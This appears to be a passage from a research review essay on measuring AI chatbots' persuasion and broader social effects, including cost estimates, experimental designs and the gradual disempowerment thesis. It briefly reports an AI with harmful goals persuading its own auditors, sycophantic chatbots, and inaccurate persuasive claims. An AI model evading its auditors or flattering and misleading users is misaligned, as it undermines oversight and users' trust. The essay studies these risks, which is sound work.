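In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin, a co-author of both large persuasion studies, argues that researchers pay too little attention to how many people a message reaches. Some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but content is rarely that many times as persuasive as average. The differences between AI models fit this pattern. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, persuasive effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

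Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what it would cost an American campaign to win over one more person with a chatbot or with a video ad. The calculation is

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person / (lasting effect × share of the effect that survives outside a survey)

The estimate of the lasting effect comes from an experiment with 5,198 people. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a policy on college fees for undocumented immigrants, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it. In both groups, support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, which used real campaign ads on three issues, the chatbot again did no better than the videos.

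People watch a video less attentively on YouTube than in a paid study. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain on YouTube, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%. Practitioners put the price of YouTube ads at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each, so the cost per persuaded person is $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

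For the chatbot, they tried out three ways of finding people to talk to it and assumed that the whole effect would survive:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The finding that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded person and traditional campaigning $100 therefore depends on treating the two very differently. If just over 2% of the ads' effect survived, ads would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods. At the median of 14%, they would cost about $7 per persuaded person. By Google's own figures, such ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, and at those prices they would be cheaper even if only 1% of the effect survived.

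The chatbot should be discounted less heavily than the ads, because someone who types a reply is paying some attention. But the costs for Meta include anyone who made a single statement, whereas the typical participant in the experiments made four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Their figures are best read as a generous estimate for AI, and even so the chatbot at most halved the cost per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" in their estimate is someone who has come to support a policy, not someone who will vote differently.

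They concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up than chatbot persuasion. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade only about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid offer, and 73 of them, or under 1%, made at least two statements to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million adults did so, the chatbot would persuade about 57,000 people.

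That is more than the 21,000 the researchers expect from a month of YouTube ads. But it assumes that the response rate would stay the same in a campaign 15,000 times as large, and that people would respond as readily to a party as to a university. The YouTube figure again uses the 1% assumption, and at 14% it would be about 294,000.

### Newer models and the 2026 campaigns

Cheaper models would make almost no difference to these estimates. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which running the model was about 5 cents, so even a free model would lower the $74 estimate by about a dollar.

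More persuasive models would have a larger effect. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four newer models on 12,988 people. On immigration, a conversation raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers had to adapt an estimate from their earlier study.

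The researchers did not follow participants up or re-estimate the costs. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost per persuaded person would fall from $48–$74 to $32–$49. Ads would still be cheaper if a little over 3% of their effect lasted. A chatbot conversation could also take up to 500 seconds, while the immigration ad lasted 43 seconds, so a campaign could show the ad several times in the time one conversation takes.

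A cheaper way of reaching people could matter more than a better model. In 2026, 1.7% of the voters texted by one American campaign's chatbot replied. At a hypothetical 2 cents per message, each reply would cost about $1.20, a third of the price of an unpaid conversation on Meta. If these conversations worked as well as those in the 2025 experiment, the cost would be about $25 per persuaded person. But the reply rate doesn't measure persuasion, and some replies may have been requests to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that as AI improves, online platforms will check more strictly who contacts their users, which would make people harder to reach.

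### Who has the conversations

The formula should use the effect on people who actually have such conversations, but the experiments measure it in people who sign up for paid studies. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta.

It's unclear which way this biases the estimates. People who seek out political conversations with a chatbot probably follow politics and know many of the arguments, which would make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans provides weak evidence for this, since AI's lead was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. But people who choose to ask a chatbot may also trust it more than people paid to talk to it.

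If the people who are easiest to reach are also the hardest to persuade, multiplying average reach by average effect overstates the population shift. Suppose half the population is interested in politics. Of these, 9% have the conversation, and it moves them by 5 pp. In the other half, only 1% have it, but it moves them by 13.8 pp. The average reach is still 5% and the average effect still 9.4 pp, but the population shift after a month is about 0.12 pp instead of 0.19 pp.

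People who avoid chatbots affect the calculation only when AI reaches them anyway, such as when a campaign uses it to text them or a search engine shows them an AI answer they didn't ask for. We can learn least about this group from the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI's lead over human persuaders held in participants' first sessions and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered.

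Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) write that people may not keep up long political discussions with an AI outside a survey, which they call a "critical bottleneck." Their participants went well beyond the required two exchanges, so keeping a conversation going may be easier than starting one. On Meta, too, 73 of the 102 people who started a paid conversation made a second statement.

### What the conversation replaces

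The last term in the formula can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on loneliness. Fifteen minutes with GPT-3 made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts did not. A chatbot may therefore help a lonely person if it replaces YouTube, but it might harm them if it replaces an evening with friends. The experiment didn't include that second comparison.

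Tappin makes a similar point about a study in which a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to apologise after a conflict. In one of its experiments, the comparison group talked with an AI instructed to regard their behaviour as unjustified. Without a chatbot, most people would have talked to someone like a spouse or a friend, who might have taken their side just as readily. Comparing two versions of a model is the right test for a developer deciding how agreeable to make it, but it doesn't show whether people are worse off because chatbots exist.

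The same applies to political information. Chatbots informed people about as well as search engines did, but Tappin reports mixed and sometimes worse results compared with material from expert bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The standard is lower if a chatbot replaces political advertising, because ads are often selective or misleading. We can't tell whether the models in the persuasion experiments were less accurate than what voters would otherwise have heard.

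People may not notice if they have switched to a worse source. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

AI could still be harmful if it replaces something better. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to know what people gave up to use it. Tappin notes that digital records miss what people do offline and that people's own accounts are unreliable. The alternatives can also change as more people use AI. For example, friends may be less available to talk because they are using chatbots too.

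The problem also affects the law. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of advice.

### Small pushes in the same direction

The worked example gives a small result partly because it assumes that few people talk to a campaign's chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots each week, so nobody has to pay for advertising to reach them. Suppose half of all adults ask the same model about an issue, and a slight, possibly unintended slant in its answers moves them by 1 pp, with 40% of that effect remaining after a month. The population shift is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 pp, about the same as in the example,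 even though each conversation has only about a tenth of the effect.

Rival campaigns push in opposite directions, whereas a slant in one model could push all its users the same way. If a million people each get advice from a different friend, and each friend leans 2 points to the left or right at random, the average lean will typically be only about 2/√1,000,000 = 0.002 points from zero, because the leanings almost cancel. If they all ask one model that leans 2 points to the left, the average lean is 2 points to the left.

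Real friends are less independent than this, since many read the same newspapers. A television channel can also give millions of people the same slant, so replacing it with a chatbot may change little. Replacing a search engine with a chatbot may also change little if both shift opinion equally, as they did in AISI's experiment on political research.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could deliberately choose which positions its models argue for, which would strengthen the case for concern. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. This would bring net direction closer to zero on issues where one side now has most of the money.

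### What an average leaves out

If chatbots agree with their users, the average opinion may not change. Suppose half the population rates a policy at 40 and the other half at 60, and each person's chatbot strengthens their existing view. The first group's rating falls to 35 and the second's rises to 65. The average is still 50, but the gap has grown from 20 to 30 points. Chen and colleagues mention polarisation as a separate risk that researchers should test for.

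An average can also hide large changes in a few people. If one person in 1,000 moves from 5 to 95 on the scale, the average rises by only 0.09 pp, but in a country of 40 million adults, 40,000 people have almost reversed their view. Strong effects could well be concentrated in a small group, just as emotional conversations with ChatGPT were concentrated among its heavy voice users.

The formula also counts only direct conversations, so it leaves out the effect of people passing on what they have heard. Chen and colleagues point out in both papers that someone could use AI to flood social media instead of holding conversations.

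Finally, the formula gives everyone equal weight, but some people's decisions affect many others. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with harmful goals could persuade the people who audit it. That might take only a handful of conversations, which would hardly change average opinion.

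## Study designs that can observe a whole population

Someone who hears a good argument from a chatbot may repeat it to a friend, who then changes her mind without ever talking to the chatbot. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

Experiments on AI persuasion usually assume that one participant's conversation with a chatbot doesn't affect other participants. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each participant separately, so the difference between their groups is the full effect of the conversations only if those conversations didn't change the control group's answers. That's a safe assumption for strangers recruited online from all over Britain. But such a study can't show what would happen if the participants' friends, newspapers and MPs had been using the chatbot too.

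Suppose a chatbot argues for reopening a railway in a town where average support is 50. Talking to the chatbot raises a person's support by 4 points. People in the town also talk to each other, which raises everyone's support by 6 points multiplied by the share of the town that talked to the chatbot.

| Share of the town that had the conversation | Average among those who had it | Average among the others | Town average |
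|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 50 |
| Half | 57 | 53 | 55 |
| Everyone | 60 | – | 60 |

An experiment that randomly assigned half the town to have the conversation would find an effect of 57 − 53 = 4 points. If everyone had the conversation, support would rise by 10. A larger sample would not help, because support has risen in the control group too.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. A chatbot that polishes job applications may double one applicant's chance of an interview, but if every applicant uses it, employers will probably still interview the same number of people. Political institutions adapt too. If a chatbot made one argument for the railway very popular, newspapers might start checking it and the other side might prepare an answer.

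### Votes among friends

The best-known measurement of interference online comes from a Facebook experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with photos of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 saw the message without photos, and a control group of about 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records.

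The message with photos raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the message without them had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72, which is wide for an experiment of this size, because only one user in a hundred was in the control group and the researchers could match only about a tenth of all users to voting records.

Bond and colleagues tested whether the effect spread by comparing friends of people who had seen the photos with friends of people in the control group. For each close friend who had seen the photos, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers estimate that, among the users they could match, the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

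The ordinary comparison between the groups missed about four-fifths of the estimated total effect. Nearly all the friends of people in the control group had seen the message, so the control group was also indirectly affected.

The 280,000 is less certain than the 60,000. When the researchers reshuffled the assignments at random, 95% of the reshuffles gave a per-friend effect between −0.181 and 0.174, so the observed 0.224 is only just outside the range expected by chance. They got the 280,000 by multiplying this small effect by millions of friendships. They found no sign that more distant Facebook friends affected turnout. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) also reports, from a second experiment in 2012, that close ties were what mattered.

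This method requires data on who is friends with whom. Facebook had this data because its users had added their friends on the site. People mostly use chatbots alone, so an AI company that wanted to repeat the experiment would have to get the data from somewhere else.

### Randomising whole communities

Researchers don't need the map if they assign whole communities instead of individuals. In a trial of deworming medicine that began in Kenya in 1998, researchers randomised 75 primary schools with more than 30,000 pupils. As *A Bayesian machine learning approach to direct and spillover effects* (2026) explains, treating some pupils may reduce the parasites in a school's surroundings and so protect their untreated schoolmates. Comparing schools includes this benefit, which a comparison of pupils within one school would have hidden.

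*Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) describes a more elaborate version in 176 villages, where health workers visited households to teach them about maternal and child health. They visited every household in 22 villages and none in another 22. In 66 others, they visited a randomly chosen share of between 5% and 75%. This allows two comparisons:

- Villages with every household visited against villages with none, which gives the total effect.
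- Unvisited households in partly visited villages against households in villages with no visits, which gives the effect that spread from neighbours.

The health workers also taught people two riddles that nobody there had heard before, presumably to trace how information travelled. Anyone in an unvisited household who knew the riddles had probably learned them from a neighbour.

A similar AI trial could give everyone in randomly chosen towns or colleges free access to a chatbot that helps with political questions. It would capture talk between neighbours and changes in the local paper, but it would miss national effects. For example, if a party changed its manifesto because of the chatbot, voters in the control towns would read the new manifesto too.

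### How many people it takes

To calculate how many people such a trial needs, researchers first choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect. For 1 pp on a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the number of people in each of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 1² ≈ 14,100

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, meaning that if the effect really is 1 percentage point, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it.

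Asking people for their opinion beforehand lets researchers adjust for much of the variation between them. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, researchers need only 36% as many participants for the same precision (1 − 0.8² = 0.36).

Randomising communities requires a larger sample than randomising individuals, because people in the same town resemble one another and each extra person adds less new information. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between communities. If it is 0.01 and each community has 500 participants, the sample must be 1 + 499 × 0.01 ≈ 6 times as large.

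| Design | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Individuals, asked once | 14,100 |
| Individuals, asked before and after | 5,100 |
| Communities of 500, asked before and after | 30,500 (61 communities) |

The last row assumes that the correlation of 0.01 still applies after adjusting for the earlier answers. Surveying more people in each town would hardly help, because the trial would need about 51 towns in each group even with unlimited participants per town.

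A study large enough to detect a 1 pp shift may also be too small. The worked example that combined reach, effect and retention gave a population shift of 0.19 pp. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 28 times as many people as detecting 1 pp, or roughly 140,000 per group, even if researchers randomise individuals and ask everyone twice.

### Paying people to start or stop

Researchers can't force anyone to use a chatbot, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used quizzes with cash prizes to get people to follow particular creators. In such a design, some people ignore the encouragement and some in the control group would have followed the creators anyway. Researchers correct for this by dividing:

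effect of use = difference in average opinion / difference in the share who use it

Suppose 30% of a group offered payment to ask a chatbot about politics does so, compared with 10% of the control group. If the two groups' average opinions differ by 0.4 percentage points, the effect of use is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 percentage points. This applies only to people who used the chatbot because of the payment. The effect could be quite different for people who would have used it anyway, or who wouldn't use it even if paid. The calculation also assumes that the payment itself doesn't affect anyone's opinion.

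Encouragement designs need many participants. If the encouragement changes the behaviour of only one person in five, a 1 pp effect on those people produces a difference of only 0.2 pp between the groups. Detecting that difference takes about 127,000 people per group, 25 times the 5,100 needed to detect a difference of 1 pp.

Paying people to stop usually changes more people's behaviour. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta, which owns both platforms, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 52,821 were willing to take part. The final sample had 19,857 Facebook users, and a parallel experiment had 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% got $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, while the others got $25 to stay off for only the first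 week. Over the remaining five weeks, the longer break reduced daily use by about 83%.

Leaving either platform did not significantly change political polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 standard deviations, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. It also made people worse at recognising recent news.

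The experiment was large enough to rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on how polarised people's views about issues were, which would be 1.2 pp on the scale in the sample-size example. But an effect this small could still matter if it lasted. Leaving Facebook reduced dislike of the other party by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, which could well be chance. Allcott and colleagues mention that this dislike has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the estimate they describe as close to zero equals about a year and a half of growth.

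The researchers also recorded what people did with the time they saved. Among participants who let them track their phones, other social media and news apps took up about a quarter of the time previously spent on Facebook. Most of the rest went to other apps or to things the tracking couldn't record. An AI trial could use the same method to measure displacement, at least on the phone.

Encouraging some people to deactivate their Facebook accounts doesn't remove interference, because everyone else keeps using Facebook. Allcott and colleagues warn that deactivating many accounts at once could change how people get information and what the media cover. To measure these effects, researchers would have to pay most people in randomly chosen towns to stop using Facebook.

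### What Meta's cooperation allowed

Meta also let researchers change what people saw during the 2020 campaign. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some consenting users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who helped lead the project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that users' political attitudes hardly changed over three months. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, attitudes also hardly changed when researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts.

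These experiments estimate the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. If all users saw the newest posts first, politicians and newspapers might write differently. The experiments therefore don't rule out that the algorithm has changed politics by changing what people publish.

Critics have also objected that Facebook changed its feed during the study. If it did, the groups are still comparable, because they were randomly assigned and were on the platform in the same weeks. But the control group's feed would be a poor guide to what Facebook normally shows. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports further changes after the study. Chatbot trials have the same problem, because a company can replace the model halfway through a year-long trial.

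The academics who led the deactivation study had the final say on the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta and registered their plan beforehand. Meta could not block publication. But Meta drew the sample, switched off the accounts and supplied the usage data, so nobody could have run the study in this form without its consent. Any experiment that changes how a commercial chatbot behaves for its ordinary users would also need the company's consent.

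### Staggered launches

Sometimes a company launches a product in one region before another. If opinions in the region that gets it early then change more than in the region still waiting, the product may be the reason:

effect = change in the early region − change in the late region

Suppose average support for a policy rises from 50% to 53% in the region that got the product early and from 48% to 50% in the region that got it late. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. This estimate includes any effect on people who never used the product but heard about it from others, because the comparison covers everyone in the two regions.

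The estimate is only right if both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The deworming trial made this likely by randomly choosing which schools would start in 1998, 1999 or 2001. A company, however, is more likely to start where it expects the most customers or the fewest legal problems, and opinion there may already be changing differently. It's also too late to study the arrival of chatbots this way in most places. Researchers could still study new features, such as memory or advertising, if companies announce in advance which regions will get them first.

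### Following people and their chats

In a *panel*, researchers put the same questions to the same people repeatedly. If the panel is representative and its members also donate their chat records, researchers can see what people asked, what the chatbot answered, and how opinions changed in the following months. They could then measure how many people have a given kind of conversation and whether the answers tend to favor one side, two of the things missing from estimates of the population effect.

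A panel alone can't show that the chats caused a change, since people who ask a chatbot about rival parties may already have half decided to switch. Researchers could address this by encouraging a randomly chosen part of the panel to use the chatbot more or less often.

Researchers have already studied donated chat histories, though not from panels like this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) relied on the right of access in European data protection law, which lets users request their conversation histories and share them with researchers. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American students over a year. With donated histories, researchers don't depend on the company to analyse the data, but 36 volunteers from one university can't represent a population.

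People who donate may also differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, the 237 donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People who were doing better and those who used the chatbot most intensively were less likely to donate. The problem may be smaller for general chatbots. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), people who agreed to a follow-up donation had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't (a median of about one conversation every four days for both). But that comparison included only established users whom the researchers had already selected.

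AI companies can link such data more easily. Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users a short pop-up survey and connected the answers to each person's account. They could then compare how people described their use with their actual use, although only for those who chose to answer.

### What AI researchers have tried

Few AI studies from 2025 or 2026 use any of these designs. There seems to be no trial that randomises whole towns to measure AI's influence on opinion, and no representative panel that combines years of surveys with donated chats.

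The trial most like the Facebook deactivation study is from summer 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, so the researchers did not need OpenAI to cut off access.

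After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group with the long break (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People in this group also reported seeing more people in person, but their emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably improve. The month-long chatbot trials could not have found this effect, because they compared different kinds of AI use with each other.

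Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the explanation may be that they had to ask other people for help. When describing how their social life had changed, about 8% of the long-break group mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. For instance, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

The result needs a larger replication. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. Over the two weeks, 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the long-break group. The researchers corrected for this statistically and got similar estimates, but the correction can't fully replace the missing answers. Participants also knew what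 they had given up, which may have influenced how they rated their loneliness.

It's unclear what would happen if everybody stopped using AI, because the participants' friends and colleagues still had it. Without it, they might also have wanted more company, making the total effect larger, or been too busy to answer questions, making it smaller. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in participants' own working time, but they did not measure how much time the participants' colleagues lost.

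One AI trial, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), did test for interference. Some patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and if their better-prepared questions changed the doctor's habits, other patients might be affected too. The researchers looked only at patients without the chatbot, and compared those whose doctor also saw chatbot users with those whose doctor saw none. They found no difference. This is useful evidence about one way AI could affect non-users, but the comparison doesn't cover others, such as patients passing on advice to friends.

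The ARIA programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a "field testing" stage. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), this stage might involve several thousand people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Field testers used a chatbot to plan a meal, prepare for a trip or ask about a television series whose ending they did not want to learn. They then filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, how likely they were to cook the recommended meal.

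This is a model test, despite its name, because NIST set the tasks and used the answers to score the applications. The pilot's three kinds of testing produced 508 annotated dialogues in total (NIST, 2025). NIST's *ARIA Design Document* leaves wider effects, such as those on the workforce, for possible later work. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning more evaluations of this kind.

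## Whether the studies test models or measure human influence over society

The experiments measure AI's influence on people, meaning how a conversation with an AI system changes what they believe, feel or do. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about *human influence over society*, which is a different kind of influence. It is the degree to which people's choices steer institutions such as the economy, culture and the state.

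The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that when public support for reopening rural railways rises by 10 points, the government becomes 8 points more likely to reopen them. People's influence over the government on this issue is then

influence = change in the chance that the government acts / change in public support = 8 / 10 = 0.8

A persuasion experiment estimates how far a chatbot can move public support, but it does not measure the 0.8 ratio. If the chatbot raises support by 10 points and the government responds as it always has, people want something different but have as much influence as before. The ratio might fall to 0.1 without anybody changing their mind if the government leaves transport policy to an AI system that gives little weight to voters' views.

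Persuading the public is worthwhile only while public opinion affects policy. If each extra point of public support makes a policy 0.8 points more likely, a company whose chatbot raises support by 10 points makes the policy 8 points more likely. At a ratio of 0.1, the same chatbot makes it only 1 point more likely. If people had lost most of their influence, perhaps nobody would try to persuade them.

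The ratio can also stay high while somebody else decides what people want. If one company could set public opinion as it liked, voters would still control the government, but the company would decide what they wanted from it. A changed opinion can therefore be a sign of lost influence, depending on how it changed and whether people can still hear other arguments and reject the ones they are given. Someone who changes her mind about railways because of a good argument has not lost influence.

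### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supports its argument with historical examples and economic theory, not experiments. Kulveit and colleagues observe that large institutions serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People keep institutions serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the deliberate acts. It is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

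Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that don't. Most people then lose their wages, and firms produce for whoever still has money to spend. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the replacement harder to avoid.

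Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a competition among ideas and customs, which spread from person to person. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, choose and spread ideas themselves, so an ideology that is bad for people could survive without human followers.

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to apply a cruel rule. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies and with automated police might not need its citizens' goodwill at all.

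Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losses in one area tend to weaken people's control over the others, and that the whole process could become irreversible. A healthy institution may therefore fail to correct an unhealthy one. For example, if wages collapse and the state pays everybody an income out of taxes on AI profits, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that needs them less than before. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising.

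This could happen just through companies, governments and individuals each doing what benefits them at the time, without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone. The paper distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable or get richer but have very little influence over society, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to obtain food, land and energy.

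### Which steps the experiments touch

| Part of the argument | What persuasion and reliance studies add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI can change what people do with small sums of money | Whether people still earn wages, and who decides on investments |
| Culture | AI can change opinions, give advice that people say they follow, and create attachment | Who makes and selects most of what people read and watch |
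| State | AI can change political opinions and get people to sign petitions | Whether governments still need taxpayers, soldiers and officials |
| Losses spreading from one area to another | Almost nothing | Whether economic power turns into political power |
| Irreversibility | How long the effects last in individuals | Whether a society could take its decisions back |

The studies bear most directly on the argument about culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions and advisers to spread because affection and patience are scarce among people, while AI systems can supply them without limit. The month-long British trial tested a small part of this and found that a warm model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by almost 6 points. Kulveit and colleagues also ask for tests of how well AI systems can affect people's emotions, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies,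 as one indicator among many.

The evidence about economic influence is much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues count voluntary donations among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, and the Save the Children experiment showed that an AI system can increase donations. But the participants still had the money and decided where it went, whereas people who had lost economic influence would have little money to give.

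Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, describe one way that distortions in individual conversations could affect institutions. Suppose officials who draft reports with AI work three times as fast, but their reports reflect their own values less well than those they would write alone. Their employers will probably prefer the faster work, and more and more important documents will drift away from what people value. For this to happen, AI has to distort the work, and the distorted work has to displace work that better reflects people's values. The conversation records offer some evidence about the first condition but none about the second.

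A cultural change could also be hard to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a reflexivity problem in which people judge their culture by preferences that the culture itself has formed, so a gradual shift caused by AI would feel to them like wanting different things. Surveys that ask people whether AI has changed them would miss it. Randomised experiments partly solve this problem, because researchers can detect a difference from the control group even if no participant has noticed a change. But to measure a change that takes twenty years, they would need a control group that had spent twenty years away from AI and from everyone who used it.

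### The case for reading them as model tests

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the AI system, its goal, the topic and the length of the conversations. Kirk and colleagues compare their method to the dose-response curves of pharmacology and toxicology. A toxicologist can find out how much of a chemical makes people ill without learning how much of it is in the tap water. Similarly, these experiments can measure how people respond to a given exposure to AI without measuring how much exposure they get in daily life.

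Chen and colleagues make a similar point about politics, using a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. Voters have to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. Most AI experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. Chen and colleagues warn that such experiments can greatly exaggerate the threat to democracy, since campaigns spend much of their money getting people to pay attention.

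In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to strengthen existing habits more than it changes them. They predict that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to bring about. They see two larger risks: AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and governments that control its development could build their preferred narratives into it. Even a large persuasion experiment would not detect either of these.

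Still, these studies are a little more than model tests, because they also describe how people react to argument. The researchers treat many of the differences between participants as findings, whereas in a pure model test those differences would be a nuisance. In the 2025 political experiments, for instance, opinions moved much further among people who had disagreed at first.

### The case for reading them as measurements of society

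The studies measure human opinions, feelings and actions, and some work to connect these with ordinary life. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the British census, asked about previous use of AI for company and support, and estimated where commercial models would fall on their warmth scale. They describe the trial as a way to understand the causal influence of these trends "on human populations". Other experiments used real petitions and money.

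Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that typed conversations are realistic. Political campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold these conversations. A text chat between strangers is therefore a real form of campaigning, though far from the only one.

Each of these features makes a study more realistic in one respect, but together they don't amount to a measurement of the population. A third of the participants in the British trial had already used AI for company or support, but their earlier use differed from the trial, in which they talked every weekday for a month with a version of Llama set to a particular warmth. The petitions were real, but the researchers chose them, paid people to hear about them and told the model to get signatures.

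Even a study that took a random sample of the whole country and observed ordinary use of ordinary chatbots would not measure the population's influence over its institutions. It would measure AI's influence on the population very well, but it would record what people thought, not whether anyone in power had to take their views into account.

### Inputs to an estimate

Tappin takes a position between the two readings, arguing that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. His example is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained for mental health treatment. Over four weeks, it improved people's symptoms compared with those of a group on a waiting list. But some research suggests that being put on a waiting list makes people feel worse. The trial may give a good estimate for patients who would have waited for months, and a poor one for those who would have seen a therapist or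 joined a support group.

On this view, an experiment provides one of the numbers needed to estimate an effect on society, and researchers have to get the others from studies of how people spend their time and what they give up to use AI. Tappin mentions time-use diaries and records of how often people still click through to websites when a search engine shows an AI summary. Hackenburg and colleagues say much the same about their own results. Chen and colleagues have gone furthest toward the full calculation by estimating what it would cost a campaign to persuade a voter.

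This seems the most accurate description of what the experiments are good for, as long as it is clear that the sum estimates a change in opinion, loneliness or knowledge. Estimating a change in people's influence over the government would also require something like the 0.8 in the railway example, which can't be measured through conversations with volunteers, however many there are.

### Critics of the disempowerment thesis

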